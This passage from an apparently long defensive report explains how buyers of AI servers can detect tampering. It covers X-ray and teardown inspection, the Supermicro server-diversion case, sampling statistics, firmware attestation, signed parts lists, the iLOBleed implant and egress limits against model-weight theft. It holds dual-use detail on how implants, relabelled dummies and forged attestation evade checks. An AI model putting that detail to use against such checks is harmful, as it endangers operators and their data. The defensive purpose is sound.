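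*PDNPulse* (2022), another paper on board inspection, describes complete reverse engineering as the most thorough method but also slow, costly and destructive. It adds that X-raying a board's full internal structure is expensive and requires removing components. Most buyers will therefore X-ray only the places where an implant would be most useful. According to Maneki, the NSA technician who found the first typewriter bug took a typewriter apart to see where a bug could fit, which let him take fewer and clearer X-rays.

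The NSA learned more by comparing a bugged typewriter with a clean one. Its staff dismantled the two side by side and filmed and photographed each part. The bugged machine had an extra spring lug and screw, among other differences. Someone who saw only the bugged typewriter could easily have taken the extra screw for a normal part.

Inspectors also get tired. The NSA offered $5,000 to whoever found a bug, and the head of the search kept the team small so that people wouldn't get in each other's way and miss something. A company could cheaply offer a similar reward and keep its inspection team small.

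If an inspector finds an unexplained part, the machine should stay unplugged with the part in place. Staff can photograph it, check the same spot on other machines and ask the manufacturer about it. The part is more likely to be an undeclared substitution than an implant, but removing it before these checks would destroy evidence of how someone attached it.

### Why a label doesn't identify a machine

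An indictment that US prosecutors unsealed in March 2026 describes an elaborate attempt to fool people inspecting servers. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, three people linked to a US server manufacturer conspired to send restricted AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Supermicro, which is not a defendant, has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor.

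The manufacturer's compliance staff wanted to confirm that the servers were still in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say the defendants had already sent them to China and replaced them with thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas. The Justice Department published photographs of some of the dummies, staged in a rented warehouse for an audit in August 2025.

Some of the same dummies were used again for a US Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, dates to December 2025. Before the inspectors came, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun and a broker allegedly unboxed the dummies and used a hair dryer "to remove and affix labels and serial number stickers" on the machines and their boxes. They then repacked them in the manufacturer's boxes while surveillance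 cameras recorded them. The stickers may have come from the real servers, but the Justice Department doesn't specify their origin in its account.

Sun has since pleaded guilty. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and that the third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court. Sun's plea makes the scheme hard to doubt, though it doesn't confirm every detail of the indictment.

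The people holding the servers were deceiving the seller and the government, whereas a buyer inspecting a delivery is the one who might be deceived. But an interceptor could use the same trick, moving a genuine server's label to an altered one of the same model so that the number matches the packing list. Switching the machine on would expose a non-working dummy but not an altered server, which would start normally.

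Staff should compare the serial number on a server's sticker with the one the server reports electronically, and with the numbers on its GPUs, network cards and power supplies. An interceptor who replaced the whole server would have to reproduce all of these numbers. Someone who controls the firmware may also be able to copy them, so the strongest identity check is attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of its identity and firmware.

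The case also shows the risk of relying on someone else's photographs. Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, reports an allegation that Sun sent pictures and videos of staged servers to an auditor who was away at entertainment paid for by the Southeast Asian company. The indictment also alleges that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped manage access during audits. A buyer can avoid this by sending its own inspectors and letting them choose which crates to open. If a contractor has to take the pictures, the buyer can ask for a newly issued code to appear beside the open machine, so old photographs can't be reused.

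### What automated inspection can find

Comparing hundreds of photographs by eye is slow. Optical inspection software can do part of the work by lining up a picture of the delivered board with one of the reference unit and marking the differences. *FPIC* (2022), a paper presenting a collection of board images for this kind of research, notes that a difference can come from the conditions of the photograph as well as from an altered part. Using the same camera, lighting and angle for both boards should reduce false alarms.

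Electrical tests can find changes that don't show up in photographs. The parts on a board share power wiring, and adding, removing or replacing a part changes the wiring's impedance (its opposition to alternating current). *PDNPulse* measures this with a probe that works on existing boards, and reports detecting board-level attacks and counterfeits. *Parasitic Circus* compares the board with a computer simulation instead of a clean sample. The tester then needs only approximate electrical values for the board's parts, but a buyer would probably still have to get the board's design from the manufacturer. Neither method is suited to detecting altered firmware, which adds no part to the board.

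Research on individual chips gives clearer error rates. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2022) compared electron microscope images of four chips with their original designs. The chips contained deliberate changes to some of their standard cells, the small ready-made blocks that carry out logical operations. According to Electronics For You, the team found every change on the chips with 90, 65 and 40 nanometer features. The team had about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one in 3,000. It missed some changes on the 28-nanometer chip, which was harder to check because a speck of dirt could hide a whole row of cells.

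In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (March 2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues reanalyzed the same images with a better method. They found every change on all four chips and had fewer false alarms on three of them. But they also found pairs of cells that do opposite things and look the same under the microscope. They used such pairs to build a back door into a small processor design, and this kind of inspection would not reveal it. The perfect detection rate therefore applies only to the changes the earlier team had made, and a careful attacker would choose different ones.

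This kind of imaging destroys the chip. Dorschel and colleagues write that nondestructive X-ray methods either need a particle accelerator or may not show enough detail. The GPUs in current AI servers also have much smaller features than any of the four chips. These limits matter less for a customs hold, where an interceptor would most likely work on the board rather than inside a chip.

Two papers report high accuracy for AI systems that look for malicious changes in chip designs. *SALTY* (Mahfuz, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2025) correctly classified more than 98% of both altered and clean examples. *TROJAN-GUARD* (2025) found 92.3% of the altered designs, and 98.66% of its alarms were correct. Both systems examine design files, so neither can inspect a delivered server.

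Even if a similar tool existed for servers, most of its alarms would be false. If five servers in a lot of 1,000 were altered and the tool correctly classified 98% of both altered and clean servers, it would flag about five altered servers and 20 clean ones. It would still be very useful, because the buyer could take apart 25 machines instead of 1,000. A higher share of *TROJAN-GUARD*'s alarms were correct, but that result wouldn't carry over to such a lot because its test data contained relatively few clean designs.

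As of October 2026, no public study seems to have measured how often any method finds an altered GPU server on delivery. A buyer can roughly estimate its own inspectors' detection rate by secretly adding a harmless part to a few machines and counting how many of them the inspectors find.

### How many servers to inspect

Few buyers have the resources to open every machine. If a buyer inspects a random sample of $n$ machines from a lot of $N$, of which $k$ are altered, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered machine is $1 - \binom{N-k}{n} / \binom{N}{n}$. The same formula applies to drawing servers from a reseller's stock.

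For 1,000 servers with five altered, inspecting 100 gives a 41% chance. The buyer would have to inspect about 450 to reach 95%.

The formula assumes that inspectors recognize every altered machine they open. If they recognize each one with probability $r$, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

$$P \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{rn}{N}\right)^k$$

The table applies this to the same lot.

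| Servers inspected | Inspectors recognize all altered servers | Half | One in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 23% | 5% |
| 450 | 95% | 72% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 97% | 41% |

A crude check that catches one altered server in ten, applied to all 1,000 servers, is as likely to find an altered one as a perfect inspection of 100. It therefore makes sense to check the seals, weight and serial numbers of every machine, open a random sample, and use X-rays or a teardown on a few. If the outside checks take 15 minutes per server, 1,000 servers need 250 hours. Opening and photographing 100 of them, at an hour each, would add 100 hours.

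The typewriters from Moscow are a real batch on which to test the formula. Six of the 44 machines that came back to the NSA were bugged. If the searchers had picked ten at random, they would have had an 81% chance of including at least one bugged machine. If they had only a 50% chance of recognizing the bug in each bugged machine they inspected, their chance of finding at least one would fall to 52%. Inspecting all 44 at that recognition rate would raise it to 98%.

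But inspectors' mistakes are often not independent. The 1978 X-rays of the typewriters' power parts, for example, couldn't have revealed a battery-powered bug, however many machines were checked. Suppose an inspection method has an even chance of being able to reveal the implant, and never misses it if it can. Inspecting ten of the 44 typewriters would then have a 40% chance of finding a bug, and inspecting all of them only a 50% chance. Once a buyer has opened a reasonable sample, trying a second method on the same machines may help more than opening others.

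Sampling is weakest when the attacker alters only one machine. The chance of picking that machine equals the share of the lot inspected, so a buyer who inspects 100 of 1,000 servers would miss it nine times out of ten. Sampling works better when the attacker has altered many machines. By the earlier estimate, a prepared team could add a chip to six of 72 servers during a two-day hold. A buyer who took apart ten of the 72 would have a 61% chance of including at least one of those six.

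Inspectors can improve on a purely random sample by using the custody records. If one crate spent half a day out of sight, they should open its machines first and then draw the rest of the sample at random. Nobody outside the inspection team should know in advance which machines will be opened. If inspectors find one altered server, the buyer should stop sampling and treat the whole lot as suspect.

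### Choosing servers for sensitive work

A buyer gets less protection than it might expect from waiting until after delivery to choose, at random, which servers will handle its most valuable models and keys.

Suppose 10 of 2,000 servers are altered and the buyer chooses 200 at random for sensitive work. The same formula gives a 65% chance that at least one altered server is among them. If the buyer needs only 20 servers for that work, the chance falls to about 10%.

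The buyer should also concentrate its inspections on the machines it has chosen. If inspectors open all 200 and recognize half of the altered ones, the chance that an altered machine remains undetected among them falls from 65% to 40%. If they recognize 90%, it falls to about 10%.

Repairs can undo this protection. If a card fails in one of the 200 servers and the buyer orders a replacement for that machine, anyone who can read the order knows which package to intercept. The buyer can avoid this by taking spare parts at random from a general stock and inspecting them before installation.

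## Verifying firmware and containing what the checks miss

Physical inspection can't detect altered firmware. Attestation often can, and software can check the chips' signed firmware measurements for every server in a delivery, so the buyer doesn't have to rely on a sample. But attestation covers only parts that can produce signed measurements, so the buyer also has to limit what an undetected implant could do.

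### How attestation works

The process depends on a root of trust, which is a small security chip or a protected area inside a larger chip. Many servers use a standard kind called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM).

1. During manufacture, the chip receives or creates a private key that never leaves it. The maker issues a certificate for the matching public key, which lets anyone check the chip's signatures but not forge them.
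2. At startup, the machine computes a hash of each piece of firmware before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes.
3. The buyer's software sends the chip a nonce, a random number for one-time use.
4. The chip signs the hashes together with the nonce.
5. The software checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, then compares the hashes with those the maker published for that firmware version.

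A TPM combines the hashes into a running value. When the machine is about to load a piece of code with hash $m$, the TPM replaces the old value with

$$P_{\text{new}} = H(P_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining the two values. Malicious code that loads late can add more hashes, but it can't restore the value a clean machine would have had. This works only if the code that runs first measures correctly, so makers try to put that code where nobody can rewrite it.

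The nonce prevents a compromised machine from reusing a report from before the tampering. On GB200 NVL switches, one interface makes the nonce optional, and the baseboard management controller (BMC) generates one if the user omits it, according to NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*. A buyer should always supply its own nonce, because the BMC is one of the parts that may have been tampered with.

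A valid signature proves only that a genuine chip made the report. A compromised BMC could in principle forward the request to a clean machine and return that machine's answer. To rule this out, the buyer can test each server with no outside connection and check that the chip's certificate matches the one the integrator recorded before shipping.

### What Nvidia's hardware can attest

A GB200 switch tray produces signed reports on the firmware of its BMC, main processor, switching chips and a reprogrammable logic chip. A TPM covers the programs that start the switch's operating system, along with some startup settings. Each of the four firmware components has a separate root-of-trust chip that measures both stored copies of its firmware. The BMC can collect these reports but doesn't hold the signing keys, so a compromised BMC could withhold a report but not forge one. This is a large improvement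 on relying on the version number the BMC reports for itself.

NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the BlueField-3 data processing unit (DPU), three generations of ConnectX network cards and the NVLink 6 switch chip as supporting attestation. NVIDIA explains that the BlueField-3's certificates contain one hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware code, and another of the firmware that runs afterward. A buyer should ask whether these hashes cover the startup stage where Lyakhov and Michael bypassed Secure Boot, and should reinstall the DPU's operating system whatever the answer.

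For a GPU, the result gives the driver and firmware versions and shows whether the nonce and measurements matched, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*. NVIDIA advertises its attestation services as a way to establish "absolute trust" in GPU infrastructure. That is too strong, because a GPU's report doesn't cover the power supply, the wiring or an extra chip on the board. Even the driver part has confused users. A developer on Nvidia's forum asked, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

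Nvidia issues the certificates and publishes the expected values, so the buyer has to trust one company for both. Anyone who stole its signing keys, or could compel the company to use them, might be able to make altered firmware pass the check. Intel offers a separate verifier for systems that combine its processors with Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's verifier still checks the GPU against Nvidia's stored values.

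Nvidia states in a privacy notice that the remote service collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity. The company could use these to learn roughly where a GPU is. A buyer with a closed cluster can avoid this by doing the comparison itself. IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* describes a public service that supplies signed reference values for GPUs, network cards and switches. Staff can download these values elsewhere and carry them into the cluster.

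A failed check doesn't prove tampering. On some Hopper GPUs, a repair permanently turns off a faulty memory channel, and NVIDIA warns that drivers older than r550.127.05 may then report a mismatch. The buyer should update the driver and repeat the test before treating such a GPU as suspect.

### Signed parts lists

Firmware attestation may not reveal a swapped memory module or power supply. Some makers therefore supply a platform certificate, a signed list of a particular machine's parts tied to the key in its security chip. In NIST's guide to the subject, *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (SP 1800-34), Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022) tested such lists on laptops and on servers from Dell, HPE and Intel.

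In Dell's version, the factory lists the parts after assembly, and Dell signs the list together with a key that the server's BMC created. On arrival, the buyer's tool checks Dell's signature and challenges the BMC to prove that it holds the key. If both checks succeed, the tool compares the list with the parts now in the server and logs every difference. The tool needs no internet connection, so it can run in quarantine.

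A legitimate repair makes the original list out of date. Under the industry standard, the owner can add a signed "delta" certificate that records the change, which builds a history of replacement parts.

The project's tests were fairly simple. The team gave Intel's tool the data for a different machine, and the check correctly failed. A simulated component swap on a virtual machine also raised an alarm. But Diamond and colleagues acknowledge they didn't test the system comprehensively or have skilled attackers try to defeat it. Some of the software was a proof of concept, and none of the machines was a GPU server.

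A parts list's main weakness is that it usually relies on the maker, model and serial number that each part reports, which a doctored part could copy. An added chip that reports nothing wouldn't appear on the list. The project's Seagate hard drives had a better safeguard, because each held its own key and signed a fresh challenge. A buyer can ask for the same protection in network cards and power supplies before ordering.

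### The order of work for a new server

The order matters because rewriting firmware destroys evidence of what was there before, and connecting a server too early could let an implant contact its operator.

| Step | What the buyer does | Whom or what the buyer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate | Connects the server only to a quarantine network with no outside route | Its own staff and network equipment |
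| Read the flash chips | Copies their contents without running the server's firmware, and compares them with the maker's files | The maker's files, the reading equipment and the technician |
| Rewrite the firmware | Installs a current version from a verified copy | The maker's signing key and whatever does the writing |
| Attest each component | Checks the signed reports of every part that supports them | The maker's factory, certificates and published values |
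| Compare the parts list | Looks for missing, extra or substituted parts | The company that compiled the list, and the parts' own reports |
| Join the network | Moves the server to a restricted network and records its normal traffic | The equipment that enforces the restrictions |

Reading the chips directly is slow but valuable, because a compromised BMC can return a clean copy of its firmware when software requests one. It can't do that if a technician reads the chip while the BMC is off. The technician needs an open case and the exact files from the maker, and has to allow for settings and logs that differ between machines. Most buyers will do this only for servers they have already opened for inspection. A direct read also won't reveal an added chip that changes the firmware on its way to the BMC, as Wood pointed out in his discussion of the Supermicro reports.

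Staff should download new firmware on a computer unrelated to the shipment and check the maker's signature. Writing directly to the flash chip is the most reliable way to install it, because the BMC's own update function depends on the firmware being replaced. Moore also found update checks that could detect a damaged file but could not verify who made it.

Writing directly to the flash is rarely practical for a thousand servers. The buyer can instead use the normal update and then use a separate root-of-trust chip to verify the flash contents. Staff should also require a specific, current version and turn on any downgrade protection, since a maker's old firmware may have known flaws but still carry a valid signature.

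### What passes the checks

The best-known firmware implant to survive an update is iLOBleed, which infected the BMCs of HPE servers. The Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported it in 2021, after investigating several incidents since 2020. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*, the attacker disguised it as a normal firmware module. When an administrator tried to update the BMC, the implant blocked the update and displayed a fake one. Amnpardaz, quoted in Security Affairs, said it knew of no earlier report of real-world malware in this firmware.

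The implant's one visible flaw was that it displayed the new version number on the old version's login page, according to Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant*. A more careful attacker could have changed the page too.

HPE told a customer that iLOBleed exploited a flaw the company had patched in 2017, and that its newer iLO 5 controller wasn't affected. The customer posted the reply in an HPE forum thread, *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022). Someone who claimed to work for Amnpardaz answered that patching an infected controller didn't remove the implant, and that an attacker could reinstall a vulnerable version on a clean one. The poster added that the iLO 5 could block such downgrades, but only if the owner turned the protection on. Both accounts can be true, because patching the flaw may not remove an implant that is already installed.

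No public evidence shows that anyone installed iLOBleed in transit. A separate chip that measures the BMC's flash would make that kind of deception much harder, but not every attack changes the firmware. Moore showed how to make a BMC run code from its configuration data on about four generations of controllers, and a reset didn't remove the code. An attestation report that covered only the firmware would still match the maker's values. The buyer should therefore erase old configuration data when rewriting a chip, and not restore it from a backup that came with the server.

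A passive part, such as an added wire, has no firmware to measure. Many cables, fans, power supplies and optical modules also can't produce a signed report. The buyer has to look for tampering with these parts by inspecting them, testing them electrically or watching for unexplained traffic.

Confidential computing protects a customer's software from whoever controls the machine. In 2025, academic researchers showed that a device on the memory bus, the connection between a processor and its memory, could undermine attestation for this technology. They used traffic on the bus to recover secret keys, which let them forge attestation reports. Intel and AMD replied that their protections were not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind.

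That reply is reasonable for a server in a locked building, but an interceptor has this kind of physical access. An inspector who opened the case would probably notice a device like the researchers', but might find nothing if an interceptor had copied a key and removed the device before delivery. The research doesn't directly affect the root-of-trust chips in Nvidia's switch trays, because they store their keys internally instead of in the server's main memory.

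### Limiting what an implant can do

BMCs should have their own management network with no connection to the internet. NVIDIA also advises operators to watch for changes in BMC firmware, settings and logins. A separate cable may not keep a BMC off the main network, because Moore notes that an administrator's command can switch some BMCs to the server's ordinary network port. Operators should therefore look for BMC addresses on the main network too. He adds that companies renting out whole servers disable the internal channel through which a customer could control the BMC, and a buyer can often disable it too.

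On the main network, operators should block all outbound connections except those to approved destinations. Diamond and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that discovers counterfeit servers because they contact addresses in foreign countries where it has no business. Under this rule, those attempts would fail and appear in the firewall's log. Requests to look up internet addresses need to go through the operator's own server, because an implant could hide data in them.

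The firewall should be on equipment that arrived separately from the servers. NVIDIA promotes its BlueField DPUs as firewalls, but a buyer can't rely on one that came with the server, because someone may have tampered with it too. DOCA Argus, NVIDIA's monitoring software for the DPU, reads the server's memory directly, so an owner who allows this access may also be giving it to a compromised DPU.

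A limit on the total data leaving the cluster makes it harder to steal a model. Suppose a service sends a million text answers a day at 4 kilobytes each, or 4 gigabytes in total. With a daily limit of 8 gigabytes, an intruder could send at most 4 gigabytes a day on top of that traffic, and would need 250 days to send a terabyte of weights. The limit has to cover the whole cluster, since many implants could each send part of the weights. Backups and other large transfers need a separate, approved route.

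Operators should keep traffic records for as long as they use the machines, since an implant may wait months before contacting whoever controls it. The record of each connection needs only the two addresses, the time and the amount of data, not the traffic itself. That takes perhaps 100 bytes, so ten million connections a day would need about 365 gigabytes a year. If researchers later identify an address that an implant used, operators can search years of records for it.

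Volume limits can't stop the theft of a key, so new machines shouldn't hold the most sensitive ones, such as those that sign software or unlock many models. The operator can keep these in a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without releasing them, and give new servers temporary credentials with narrow permissions. This doesn't protect a model running on a compromised server, because the server needs usable weights in its memory. The operator could therefore use new machines for routine work during their first several months, which costs less than leaving them idle.

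### Responding to an anomaly

Staff should first rule out innocent causes by repeating the test with current software and asking the manufacturer for the correct reference data, without installing new firmware on the suspect server.

If the anomaly remains and the server is running, staff should disconnect it from every network but leave the power on at first. Cutting the power would erase the memory of the server and its BMC, which may contain evidence. Disconnecting the server also prevents an attacker from sending a command to destroy data, and Moore notes that iLOBleed could wipe disks on command. If the server has already started deleting files or damaging equipment, staff should cut the power. If the server has never been switched on, staff should leave it off.

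Leaving a suspected implant connected could reveal its operator and lead investigators to other altered machines. But it also gives the operator more time to use it, and most companies lack the expertise to control that risk. They should disconnect the server and leave the implant in place for a specialist to examine. A company should keep the server connected only if it holds no real data, can't reach other systems, and has specialists watching it.

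Staff should copy the memory, logs and flash contents, ideally with a specialist's help. They should record a hash of each copy so that anyone can later check it is unchanged. They should also take photographs and log everyone who handles the machine. One person should keep the original packaging and seals.

The next step is to check sister machines from the same shipment, as well as machines of the same model that arrived by other routes. The pattern can narrow down the cause:

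| Where the anomaly appears | Most likely explanations |
|---|---|
| All machines of the same revision, whatever their route | An undocumented design change; possibly factory insertion |
| Several machines from one shipment | A different production batch; possibly tampering in transit |
| Machines that one technician serviced | A shared replacement part or setting; possibly tampering on site |
| One machine only | A fault or repair; possibly targeted tampering |

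The seller's remaining stock can also help show whether a problem began before delivery. In the NIST guide's hypothetical case, the reseller finds the same counterfeit components in its own warehouse, which suggests that it did.

If the host state is a suspect, the company should initially tell only a few people, using phones and accounts that don't depend on the affected network. One of them should be a lawyer who knows the host country's laws, which may require the company to report the incident or forbid it to remove evidence. The company can then contact its home government's cybersecurity agency and the manufacturer. It should be careful about telling the local data center operator, which may have to obey the host state.

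Sending the server abroad for examination could give the same customs service access to it again, and may require an export license. If the law allows, the company should first send copies of the evidence out of the country and bring an independent specialist to the machine. It should also avoid accusing the host state too early, since others may have had the same access. Customers whose data or models were on the server may need a warning long before anyone knows who was responsible.
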